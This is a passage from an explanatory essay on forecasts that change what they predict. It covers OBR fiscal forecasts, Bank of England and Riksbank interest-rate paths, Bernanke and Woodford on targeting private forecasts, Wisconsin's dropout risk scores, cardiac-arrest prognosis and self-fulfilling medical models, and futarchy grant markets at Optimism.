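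The OBR has to include the promised rises in fuel duty in its forecasts. In March 2025 it called them "seldom-implemented" but still counted £4.6 billion from them in 2029–30. That was nearly half of Reeves's margin, and almost as much as the welfare cuts were supposed to save. She extended the freeze that November, and Healey extended it again, to July 2027. If the duty stays frozen until 2029–30, his margin will be £10.2 billion instead of £14.5 billion.

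Suppose a chancellor has promised a fuel duty rise worth £4 billion a year and needs that money in the target year to meet her fiscal rule. Each autumn she delays the rise by one year. She loses the revenue for the coming year, but the OBR must still assume that the rise will be in force by the target year, so most of the £4 billion still counts towards her margin against the rule. The margin shrinks slightly because she also loses the inflation increases she skipped. Reeves's freeze in November 2025 cost £2.4 billion in the following year and £0.9 billion a year in the medium term.

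The OBR's forecast is therefore conditional on the government doing what it says it will do. Central banks have a similar problem when they choose which path of interest rates to assume. A conditional forecast can be sound even if its condition is unlikely to be met, but then it's a poor guide to what will happen. Ministers can also influence the OBR's forecast, even though they don't write it, because they choose the condition.

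A government can also improve its forecast by calling its tax rises policies and its expensive spending plans ambitions. If ministers describe a plan as an ambition, the OBR asks the Treasury whether it is firm policy and leaves it out of the central forecast if it isn't. In March 2025 the government had an ambition to raise defence spending to 3% of GDP in the next parliament. The OBR calculated that this would cost £17.3 billion in 2029–30 terms, well over the whole margin against the fiscal rule, but the cost didn't count against the rule.

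Governments may also fail to carry out the programs they promise. In 2023 the OBR assumed that expanding talking therapy for people with mental health problems would raise employment by 10,000, but the government never delivered the expansion.

The OBR tries to expose these problems by listing the policies it doubts and publishing the margin without the fuel duty rise next to the official one. Freedman calls its forecast the one part of the budget that governments can't control, which is true of its judgments about the economy. The OBR also reports that ministers have put no pressure on it to change its conclusions. But the official margin determines whether the chancellor meets the fiscal rules, and it includes the duty rise.

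### Bias when governments write their own forecasts

Making chancellors responsible for their own official forecasts could easily be worse. They had that responsibility before 2010, and finance ministers in many countries still do. The economist Jeffrey Frankel studied official forecasts from 33 countries in a 2011 paper, *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*. On average, governments expected faster growth and healthier budgets than they got, and they were more optimistic during booms and when forecasting three years ahead.

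Fiscal rules seemed to make this bias worse. Euro-area governments were supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and Frankel found their forecasts even more biased than those of other countries. *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, his 2013 paper with Jesse Schreger, found that governments whose deficits were already above the limit tended to forecast a rapid improvement that didn't come. A minister who must produce a low forecast deficit will find it much less painful to assume better growth than to raise taxes.

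Frankel and Schreger also found less bias in euro-area countries with an independent body that provided budget forecasts. Frankel's 2011 paper reports a similar pattern in Chile, where panels of outside experts estimate the long-run copper price and the economy's trend. Chile's official forecasts weren't too optimistic even in a boom. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because countries that create independent forecasters may already be more careful with money.

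Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. The OBR has lowered its productivity forecasts several times since 2010, and productivity has still fallen short of them. In every forecast from March 2022 onward, it expected borrowing to fall by about half a percent of GDP a year, but borrowing stayed around 5% of GDP for four years. The OBR attributes this to economic shocks, weak growth, and governments that postponed their own plans. This looks like the recovery that was forecast but never happened in Frankel and Schreger's data, except that in Britain some of the optimism comes from the policies the OBR has to assume.

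### Whether small forecast changes should alter policy

Supporters of binding rules argue that without them, governments will keep promising to borrow less later. Lenders also watch the rules. An investor quoted by City AM in March 2025 said that the market judged the chancellor's credibility by her margin, and that he would have preferred one of £20 billion. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, has criticized how chancellors use the rules but called the aim of paying for day-to-day spending from revenue "commendable".

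Critics mostly object to thin margins and a pass-or-fail test. Before the November 2025 budget, the IFS estimated from past forecast changes that a chancellor with a £10 billion margin had only a two-in-three chance of still meeting the borrowing rule the next spring without new tax rises or spending cuts. The chance of getting through three years of forecasts without needing any was one in five. The IFS argued that this creates damaging uncertainty and hinders good policymaking. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has also criticized chancellors for adjusting policy in response to small changes in the forecast.

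The events of March 2025 strongly support the critics. Disability benefits affect people for decades, yet a slight fall in interest rates could have closed the gap that prompted the last £500 million of cuts. The problem is treating a forecast of −£4 billion as a failure and one of £10 billion as a success when the OBR itself thinks the chance of a surplus is close to even in both cases. None of this counts against having an independent forecaster.

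A larger margin would make these sudden corrections rarer, but the OBR estimates that Healey would need about £50 billion for a 70% chance of meeting the rule. That would require roughly £35 billion more in tax rises or spending cuts by 2029–30. A cheaper approach would be to correct only part of a shortfall at each budget, since some forecast changes later reverse. But a chancellor could use that flexibility to postpone tax rises every year, as chancellors already do with fuel duty.

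## Central banks and inflation forecasts that depend on the interest rate

A central bank can adjust its response to a forecast by degrees, whereas the chancellor either passes or fails her borrowing rule. The Bank of England aims to keep inflation at 2%, mainly by setting Bank Rate, which influences the interest rates that lenders charge. When the Bank raises Bank Rate, households and companies spend less and prices rise more slowly. The November edition of the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) cites studies in which the effect on inflation peaks after anything from nine months to four years. Because of this delay, the Bank has to set the rate according to where it expects inflation to go.

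Inflation two years from now depends partly on the interest rates the central bank sets in the meantime, and the bank will choose those rates by looking at inflation forecasts. Anyone forecasting inflation therefore has to assume something about the bank's decisions.

### Three assumptions about future interest rates

Suppose a central bank's interest rate is 3%, and energy prices have just risen. If the rate stays at 3%, inflation in two years will be 3%. Each percentage point added to the rate lowers inflation by half a point, so the bank needs a rate of 5% to hit its 2% target. Traders expect the bank to raise the rate only to 4%.

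| Assumed interest rate | Inflation forecast | What a forecast above 2% means |
|---|---|---|
| Today's rate, 3% | 3% | The rate should rise |
| The rate markets expect, 4% | 2.5% | The rate should rise by more than markets expect |
| The bank's own plan, 5% | 2% | The bank accepts a temporary overshoot, or it needs a new plan |

All three forecasts describe the same economy, and each is correct given its assumptions. A forecast that holds the rate constant is the easiest to interpret, but it usually turns out wrong because the bank acts on it. In this respect it resembles the forecast that the OBR gives the chancellor before she chooses any new measures.

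The Bank of England's main forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path markets expect, which makes the forecast harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Bank raised Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%. Market prices implied a rate of 4.9% at the end of 2027 and 4.7% at the end of 2029. On that assumption, the Bank forecast inflation of 4.0% at the end of 2027, largely because of energy prices, then 2.0% a year later and 1.8% at the end of 2029. The last figure suggested that rates should still rise, but by a little less than markets expected, although someone who saw only that figure might think the Bank was about to cut rates.

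Traders read these forecasts too. In the example, they infer from a forecast of 2.5% that an interest rate of 4% is too low. If they come to expect 5%, the bank's next forecast will be 2%, and it will no longer contain a signal. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, calls this back-and-forth "a convoluted fixed-point problem at the best of times". Taylor is one of the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets Bank Rate. He says the committee sometimes had to use judgment to adjust its forecast substantially, so that traders would draw the right conclusion about interest rates.

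Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes a path for its own interest rate and bases its inflation forecast on that path. The forecast should return to the 2% target, because the bank picks a path that achieves this in its model. If forecast inflation stays above target for a while, the bank may have decided that a faster return would put too many people out of work. A forecast of 2% is not evidence that policy is right, since the bank would forecast 2% even if it had badly misjudged the effect of interest rates.

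### When a bank acts only on private forecasts

Some economists proposed in the 1990s that central banks should set policy using the average private inflation forecast, or the price of a futures contract on consumer prices. This has the same appeal as a company prediction market, because outsiders may know things the bank doesn't.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found a basic flaw in setting interest rates to keep private inflation forecasts on target. Their model has slowly adjusting prices and shocks to both supply and demand, but the earlier example shows the logic. Suppose private forecasters know whether energy prices will push up inflation, but the bank doesn't. At an interest rate of 3%, inflation will be 3% with an energy shock and 2% without one. The bank announces that it will set whatever rate keeps private forecasts at exactly 2%.

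If the policy works, forecasters predict 2% with or without the shock. The bank then sees the same forecast in both cases and can't tell whether to set the rate at 5% or 3%. Whichever rate it chooses, inflation will be a point higher with the shock than without it, so a forecast of 2% can't be right in both cases. If forecasters give different numbers in the two cases, at least one isn't 2%, and the bank has failed to do what it announced. Trial and error won't help, because forecasters who expect the bank to succeed will predict 2% from the start.

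Bernanke and Woodford conclude that strict targeting of private forecasts is usually inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, an outcome in which people forecast as well as their information allows and the bank follows its rule. This means that under strict targeting there is usually no self-consistent forecast.

A milder rule does have a solution. Let the bank raise its rate by *k* points for every point by which the private forecast, *f*, exceeds 2%. After an energy shock, a correct forecast has to satisfy

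f = 3 − 0.5k(f − 2)

which gives f − 2 = 1/(1 + 0.5k). Without the shock, the correct forecast is 2%.

| Reaction, k | Private forecast after a shock | Interest rate | Actual inflation | Effect of a 0.1-point survey error on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 4% | 2.5% | 0.2 points |
| 18 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1.8 points |
| 198 | 2.01% | 4.98% | 2.01% | 19.8 points |

As the bank reacts more strongly, inflation gets closer to target, but the forecast gives less warning of shocks. With the strongest reaction in the table, the only sign of a serious energy shock is a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the survey average. If a few forecasters round their answers and shift that average by a tenth of a percentage point, the bank changes its rate by almost 20 percentage points. Bernanke and Woodford similarly conclude from their fuller model that policies close to strict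 targeting are likely to work badly.

Interest-rate rules based on inflation forecasts can also allow more than one outcome. Suppose companies raise their prices by the forecast rate of inflation unless the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) changes. If the bank raises its rate by one point for each extra point of forecast inflation, the real rate stays the same, so a forecast of either 2% or 5% would come true. Raising the rate by more than one point would fix this simple case, but Bernanke and Woodford found that economies with forecast-based rules are particularly prone to having more than one possible outcome.

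The private forecasts lose their information because they already include the bank's response. If the bank instead asked what inflation would be at an interest rate of 3%, forecasters would answer 3% after a shock and 2% otherwise, and the bank could act on the answer without making it wrong. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, notes that Bernanke and Woodford considered a similar approach, in which the bank puts private estimates of the shocks into its own model. The bank would still need to know that each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. This is why they think central banks ultimately need an explicit model of the economy.

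### Supervisors who act on share prices

Share prices can lose information in the same way. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies directors, activist shareholders, bank supervisors and others who use a company's market price to decide whether to intervene. Investors anticipate the intervention, so the price already includes its effect.

Suppose a supervisor can order costly measures that raise the value of a bank's shares by $30 each. She wants to use them only if a share would otherwise be worth less than $80. Investors know what the bank is worth, but she doesn't. If a share would be worth $60 without the measures, investors who expect her to act will pay $90. They will also pay $90 for a share in a healthy bank that is worth that much without help, so she can't tell the two banks apart by their share prices. If she does nothing at that price, the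 weak bank's shares are worth only $60. But if they trade at $60, she can see that the bank is weak and will intervene, making them worth $90.

Her own examiners can solve the problem even if their information is imprecise. Say they find that a share would be worth between $70 and $90 without the measures. She can't decide from this range alone whether to act, but it rules out a value of $60, so a price of $90 now means that the bank is healthy. A price of $105 means that the shares would be worth $75 without help and that investors expect her to provide it, so in this range the weaker bank has the higher share price.

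Bond and his coauthors describe market prices and a supervisor's own information as complements, because the price is more useful to a supervisor who already knows a lot. In an earlier version on bank supervision, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott show that a regulator can feasibly base interventions on prices only if the gap between what the market knows and what the regulator knows is not too large. Regulators therefore cannot count on market prices to replace inspections.

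Intervention may also discourage investors from trading on what they know. An investor who discovers that a bank is in trouble can bet against its shares, but she makes less money if the falling price alerts the supervisor, who then rescues the bank. Bond and Goldstein (2009) model this effect in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* and find that it can make prices less informative. An employee who bets that a project will be late faces the same risk if her manager watches the market and adds staff.

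### Treating outside forecasts as one input

A central bank can avoid most of these problems by setting interest rates with its own models and data and treating private forecasts as one input. According to Woolsey, Bernanke and Woodford also suggested that officials explain in public why they disagree with outside forecasters.

Some evidence suggests that central banks know enough to do this. Romer and Romer (1996) found in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* that the US central bank had considerable information about inflation that commercial forecasters lacked. That study is 30 years old, but *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite large errors in recent years.

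Woolsey objects that nobody, including the central bank, has the true model of the economy. He wants the bank to adjust its policy somewhat in response to private forecasts, even when it thinks they are wrong. This doesn't conflict much with Bernanke and Woodford's result, which is most serious for a bank that relies entirely on private forecasts. In the example, the forecast still rises by half a point after an energy shock if the bank reacts moderately.

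### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

A central bank that relies on its own models has to maintain them. Inflation rose sharply around the world in 2021 and 2022, and the Bank of England, like most forecasters, failed to predict the rise. In 2023 its governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate by about as much as those of other central banks, but that some of its software was out of date and its main economic model had significant shortcomings. The model assumed that people always expect 2% inflation in the long run, so its inflation forecasts tended to return to target. A 2% forecast from this model is therefore weak evidence that the Bank has done enough to bring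 inflation back to target.

Bernanke also criticized how much the Bank relied on a single central forecast. If that forecast shows high inflation, the committee has a reason to raise interest rates but can't tell from the forecast how far to raise them or for how long. He cited the Swedish economist Lars Svensson, who argued that policymakers should make a separate forecast for each policy they are considering and choose the one with the best expected outcome.

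Bernanke recommended that the committee regularly compare alternative scenarios, including different paths for interest rates, and publish some of them. He also recommended that it give the central forecast less prominence and warn the public clearly when it disagrees with the market path for interest rates that the forecast assumes. He advised against quietly adjusting the forecast to offset that path, because this would mislead traders about the interest rates the committee thought necessary. When the Bank published his review, it committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

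| Bernanke's advice | What the Bank had done by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give the central forecast less prominence | Left it out in April 2026, but later restored it |
| Publish alternative scenarios | Published two alongside the central forecast |
| Compare different interest rate policies | Simulated two policy rules for the central forecast and each scenario |
| Investigate past forecast errors | Started a separate evaluation report |
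| Drop the fan charts that show uncertainty | Kept them, but stopped using their shape to show which way the risks lean |
| Consider later whether to publish its own rate path | Still used the market path |

In April 2026, with war in the Middle East making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor thinks scenarios can't replace a central forecast, because forecasters have to build each scenario as a departure from some central case.

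Both November 2026 scenarios use the same market path for interest rates as the central forecast. At the end of 2028, inflation is 3.0% in the scenario with higher energy prices and 1.2% in the one with weaker demand. The Bank would probably react before inflation reached either level, so these figures are better seen as a measure of how much it would need to do. The policy simulations come closer to what Bernanke wanted. In one simulation, interest rates average 0.7 percentage points higher than in the central case if energy prices are higher, and 0.5 points lower if demand is weaker. The Bank says the rules used in these simulations inform its decisions but don't determine them.

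The Bank's first *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a useful way to check a conditional forecast whose assumptions proved wrong. Staff reran the models behind the August 2021 forecast with the actual energy prices, interest rates, exchange rates and government budgets that followed. Taylor reports that energy prices and other global factors explain much of the error at the peak of inflation in late 2022. This is a fair defense of the forecasters, who couldn't have foreseen the invasion of Ukraine, but it is much weaker evidence that they know how strongly interest rates affect inflation, because the calculation uses the Bank's own models.

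Taylor mainly objects to the market path, which he says has predicted interest rates very poorly for at least 20 years. It includes a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing uncertainty, so it can be higher than the rates they expect. He argues that this distorted the forecasts from February 2025 to February 2026. With rates assumed to be that high, inflation would have ended up below target unless spending recovered strongly, so the forecasts implied a recovery that never came. The Bank repeatedly had to lower its inflation forecast and raise its unemployment forecast.

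Taylor would prefer a path that staff produce from a model, as at the Riksbank. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to the review from academics and market economists, who discussed at length whether the committee should publish the path it prefers. One objection is that the committee's nine members may not agree on a path. Taylor replies that policymakers in Sweden and the United States disagree too, and that his own committee already uses a market path that its members dispute.

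He also hopes that a published path would steady market expectations. That would make policy more predictable, but if traders copied the Bank's path, the Bank would learn less from their prices about whether they thought the path was right.

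## Risk scores in Wisconsin schools and in hospitals

Schools and hospitals use predictions to decide which people to help, so researchers can sometimes compare people who got help with similar people who didn't. A central bank, by contrast, sets one interest rate for a whole economy, so it never sees what would have happened at another rate.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). Every year it gave schools a score for each public middle school student, the estimated probability that the student would finish high school on time. A computer model calculated the score from more than 40 facts, including test results, family income, race and the size of the school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000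 eighth graders with what later happened to them.

DEWS also sorted students into three risk groups. For most students, a score below about 75.5% meant high risk, a score above about 81.5% meant low risk, and a score in between meant moderate risk. DEWS labeled about 11% of students high risk. Fewer than 70% of them graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and 97% of the low-risk group.

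The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first but didn't require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never told schools exactly how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students got.

### Students on either side of the cutoff

A high-risk label should be a self-defeating forecast, because it is supposed to bring help that keeps the student in school. But high-risk students will usually graduate less often than others even with effective help, so comparing the groups' graduation rates can't show whether the help works.

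Perdomo and his coauthors used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. A student who scores 75.4% is almost identical to one who scores 75.6%, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause. The same method works for grants awarded above a funding cutoff.

The comparison covered 1,888 students within one percentage point of the line, all in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about equal to the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated effect of being labeled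 moderate risk rather than low risk was 2.2 points and just as uncertain.

Even a precise estimate would apply only to students near the cutoff. A student with a score of 30% might gain more from tutoring, or might need far more help than a school can offer. The label itself might also harm students. A former Milwaukee student told The Markup that when the system lists children as high risk, "you're not even giving them a chance" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). If the label discouraged some students while tutoring helped others, the estimate would show only the net effect.

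### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They built one model that used everything known about a student and another that used only facts about the school and district. For each model, they selected the 11% of students rated most likely to drop out. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

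The full model was therefore better at finding future dropouts, but its extra accuracy would not produce more graduates if help added 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who wasn't already almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is 7,150 students, and helping them would produce about 360 extra graduates whichever model chose them.

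This argument assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which the data can't establish. The students picked by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help. Choosing schools also lets the state pay for things it can't provide to individual students, such as smaller classes. The main drawback is that it misses struggling students in good schools.

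The result depends on how unequal Wisconsin's schools are. The state has more than 500 high schools, and five of them account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and his coauthors warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City.

### Patients who die after a prediction of death

Hospitals also use predictions to decide when to stop treatment. After doctors restart a patient's heart, the patient may remain in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. Doctors then test the patient's reflexes, brain activity and blood for signs of severe brain damage. If the outlook is poor, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* calls withdrawal of life support the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, occurring in 40–80% of comatose survivors.

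When doctors stop life support because of a poor prognosis, almost every patient dies, whether or not the prognosis was right. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that doctors therefore can't learn from a mistaken prognosis. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, separates predictions that change a patient's outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The prediction changes the outcome if the patient would otherwise have recovered, but only how death comes about if the patient would have died a week later anyway. Hospital records look the same in both cases.

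If doctors withdraw treatment because of a bad test result and the patient dies, medical researchers can mistakenly count the death as evidence that the test is accurate, which makes other doctors more willing to rely on it.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a rule can stay in use after the predictions behind it have become wrong. Suppose a hospital reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and its model predicts a lower chance for certain transplant patients. If the machine later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it never uses the machine on those patients.

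Experts can look for hidden mistakes by reviewing the deaths. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had 38 specialists review 1,431 patients from one center who had died, most after doctors withdrew life support and the rest from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. For 36% of the patients, every reviewer estimated that, had treatment continued, the chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive would have been below 1%. For 16%, every reviewer put it at 1% or more, and for the remaining 48% they disagreed. For 14% of all the patients, at least one reviewer put it at 10% or more.

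These are still the opinions of reviewers who knew that the patients had died. Many of the reviewers probably learned what to expect in hospitals that withdraw treatment.

### Patients whose doctors kept treating them

Better evidence comes from South Korea and parts of Italy, where doctors rarely withdraw life support. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 497 patients from two international trials. The patients' doctors had withdrawn treatment more than three days after the cardiac arrest because they expected a poor recovery. Six months later, only one patient could live independently, so the doctors' predictions seemed almost perfect.

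The researchers then matched as many of these patients as they could with Korean and Italian patients of similar age, medical history and test results. European guidelines list several signs of a poor outcome and treat two or more as strong evidence.

| | Treatment withdrawn | Korean matches | Italian matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more bad signs: living independently | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two or more bad signs: alive but severely disabled | 0% | 15% | 25% |
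| All matched patients: living independently | At most 0.3% | 18% | 26% |

The prediction that patients with two or more bad signs wouldn't regain independence was right, since none of the 202 matched Korean and Italian patients did. A prediction that they would die was partly self-fulfilling, because some would have survived with severe disabilities if treatment had continued. Many families would not want that for a relative, but withdrawing treatment to avoid severe disability is different from withdrawing it in the belief that death is certain.

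The results for patients with one bad sign or none are more worrying. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that up to 18% of these 194 patients, or as many as 35 people, might have recovered their independence if treatment had continued. The estimate is exploratory, and matching can't account for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. Patients and hospitals in the three groups also differed in ways the records don't capture.

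A German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), supports both findings. It followed 101 patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors kept treating them for at least four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more bad signs, and none of them recovered well. With so few patients, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no good recoveries even if the true chance of one were 17%. The 202 Korean and Italian patients are much stronger evidence, because the same calculation for them gives about 1.5% instead of 17%.

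The German results also suggest that doctors should repeat the tests. One patient had two bad signs in the first week, but both had disappeared by the second, and the patient recovered well. Relying on each patient's first reflex test instead of the last would have raised the share of recovering patients with a bad result from 3% to 18%. At the center that Elmer and colleagues studied, half of the withdrawals for poor neurological outlook came within 76 hours of the arrest.

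### A model that harms patients and looks more accurate

A computer model can make this problem harder to notice, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Their example is a cancer center that gives radiotherapy to all its dying patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the center decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops treating them, even though radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors and could have helped these patients.

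Suppose the center has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gives all of them radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, and the model learns to predict 60% and 40%. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors, but without it only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumors survive. If the center then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, those with fast-growing tumors no longer get radiotherapy, and 20 more of them die within six months.

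Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Before the change, 60% of survivors had slow-growing tumors and 60% of those who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterward, those shares were 75% and 67%, and the AUC was 0.71. The model seems to have improved because using it widened the gap between the two groups.

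Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not an isolated case. They consider a model that divides patients into two groups, in a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps every patient at least a little, and the hospital now gives it only to those with a good predicted outcome, the AUC can't fall. This holds however accurate the model was initially, so a good result on past patients doesn't rule out this problem.

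The harm does show up in calibration. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors will survive, but only 20% do. If a hospital retrained the model on these outcomes, the model would predict 20%, which is correct as long as the hospital keeps withholding the treatment.

### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

The opposite happens when a warning leads to effective help. Suppose a model divides 200 patients into two groups of 100. Without treatment, 40 patients in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks from 40 to 15. The number of false alarms among the 100 high-risk warnings then rises from 60 to 85, and the additional 25 are patients whose heart attacks the drug prevented.

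| | Radiotherapy model | Heart attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of using the model | 20 more deaths | 25 fewer heart attacks |
| AUC before and after | 0.60, then 0.71 | 0.70, then 0.56 |
| Mean squared error before and after | 0.24, then 0.22 | 0.17, then 0.14 |
| Prediction and result for the affected group | 40% predicted, 20% survived | 40% predicted, 15% had a heart attack |

A hospital that relied on AUC would keep the harmful model and drop the useful one. Squared error improves in both cases and calibration gets worse in both, so a hospital can't use either measure to tell the models apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it hasn't changed any treatment that mattered.

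This makes Wisconsin's accuracy figures harder to interpret. Early work on DEWS reported an AUC of 0.86, but the scores that schools received had an AUC of only 0.80. Successful help could cause such a fall, but so could a model that works less well on new students. The scores were also much too low. White students with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time, as did non-white students with a score of about 60%. Help that adds around 5 points can't explain gaps of 45 and 20 points, so most of the error must have come from the model. Because the scores were further off for white students, a school that started with the lowest scores would reach white students before non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

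### Testing a score by what it changes

To measure a score's accuracy, researchers need outcomes that the score didn't influence. They can calculate the score without showing it to anyone who might act on it, or use records from places where people don't act on such predictions. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* takes the second approach, using records of Korean cardiac arrest patients. Its predictions come close to forecasting what will happen if treatment continues, which is what a family deciding about life support needs to know. Elmer and colleagues caution that even in Korea, doctors may treat a patient less intensively if they expect a poor outcome.

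In *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)*, a trial protocol, an outside doctor assesses each unconscious patient after at least 72 hours without knowing which sedation the patient received. This prevents opinions about sedation from biasing the prognosis, but a poor prognosis can still lead to withdrawal of life support and death.

Finding out whether a score helps people requires a different kind of study. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or hospitals can see the score, then comparing the outcomes of all their patients. Randomizing individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start treating the others differently. Comparing results before and after a hospital adopts a score is weaker still, because other things change at the same time.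 Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI nevertheless seem to focus mostly on predictive performance.

Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. Roughly half the schools were assigned to use an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. A later trial in 41 schools had similar results after two years. Neither trial ran long enough to determine whether the warnings raise graduation rates.

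Newer school evaluations mostly rely on weaker designs. *Montana Early Warning System for dropout prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) examines how schools' use of that state's system between 2012 and 2020 related to graduation. The schools that use the warnings most may also be better run, so higher graduation rates at those schools wouldn't prove that the warnings worked. A review by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP) draws on the two randomized trials and a 2025 study by Canbolat, which used a cutoff comparison like Wisconsin's to measure the effect on absence.

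A trial of a risk score also tests how people respond to it, so a disappointing result doesn't necessarily mean the score is bad. A counselor may read an accurate warning but have no tutor to offer. Wisconsin can't check how often this happened because it kept no systematic record of the help students received. Perdomo and his coauthors think the main obstacle is a lack of help that reliably works, because the students who need it are fairly easy to find.

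## Conditional markets that awarded grants at Optimism and Uniswap

In 2025 two cryptocurrency organizations used conditional markets to decide who should get grants. People bet on how much each applicant would grow if it received a grant, and the applicants with the highest prices got the money. Both organizations were testing futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to choose the option that conditional markets forecast will do best on an agreed measure. Prices also determined the decision at General Electric, while managers at Google and Ford could ignore their markets' prices.

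### Blockchains and total value locked

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no bank in charge. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs that make loans or exchange digital currencies. Optimism makes software for building faster and cheaper networks on top of Ethereum, and calls these networks the Superchain. The Optimism Collective is a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), meaning its members vote on how to spend its funds. It pays grants in its own currency, OP. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that just one of its grant programs has awarded more than $100 million.

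Uniswap began as a program for swapping currencies. The company behind it later built its own network, Unichain, using Optimism's technology, according to Fortune's *Key DeFi service Uniswap launches its own blockchain* (2024). The Uniswap Foundation gives grants to attract users and developers.

Both organizations measured growth by total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of what users have deposited in a project's programs. For a lending service, TVL includes the money people have supplied for loans and the collateral borrowers have put up. Anyone can look up TVL in public records, but it's a crude measure of success. If a project's deposits are all in ether, Ethereum's currency, and ether rises 20%, its TVL rises 20% without any new customers. Projects can also pay people to make deposits, and those people may withdraw them when the payments stop.

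### How Optimism's market worked

The company Butter built the markets for both organizations. The joint announcement, *Futarchy Meets Governance* (Koen, 2025), said the aim was for people to predict what grants would achieve instead of voting for their preferred recipient.

In Optimism's market, traders forecast how much each of 22 projects would increase its total value locked (TVL) on the Superchain over 84 days if it received 100,000 OP. Each forecast started at $50 million, and traders bought "UP" tokens to raise it or "DOWN" tokens to lower it. The five projects with the highest average price over the 24 hours to noon on March 20, 2025, won grants. Optimism measured their growth on June 12.

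Traders used play money, and the best forecasters could win OP. Optimism explained before the launch that newcomers would get 50 play tokens and people with a record in its governance would get more. Giving away play money gave people a reason to open many accounts. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten sign-ups. The remaining 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades.

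Optimism's Grants Council, the committee that normally awards such grants, separately ranked the same projects and also awarded five grants. No project could receive two grants, so when the market had already funded one of the council's top choices, the council's grant went to the next project on its list.

| Project | Market's forecast of growth | Market rank | Council rank | Grant came from |
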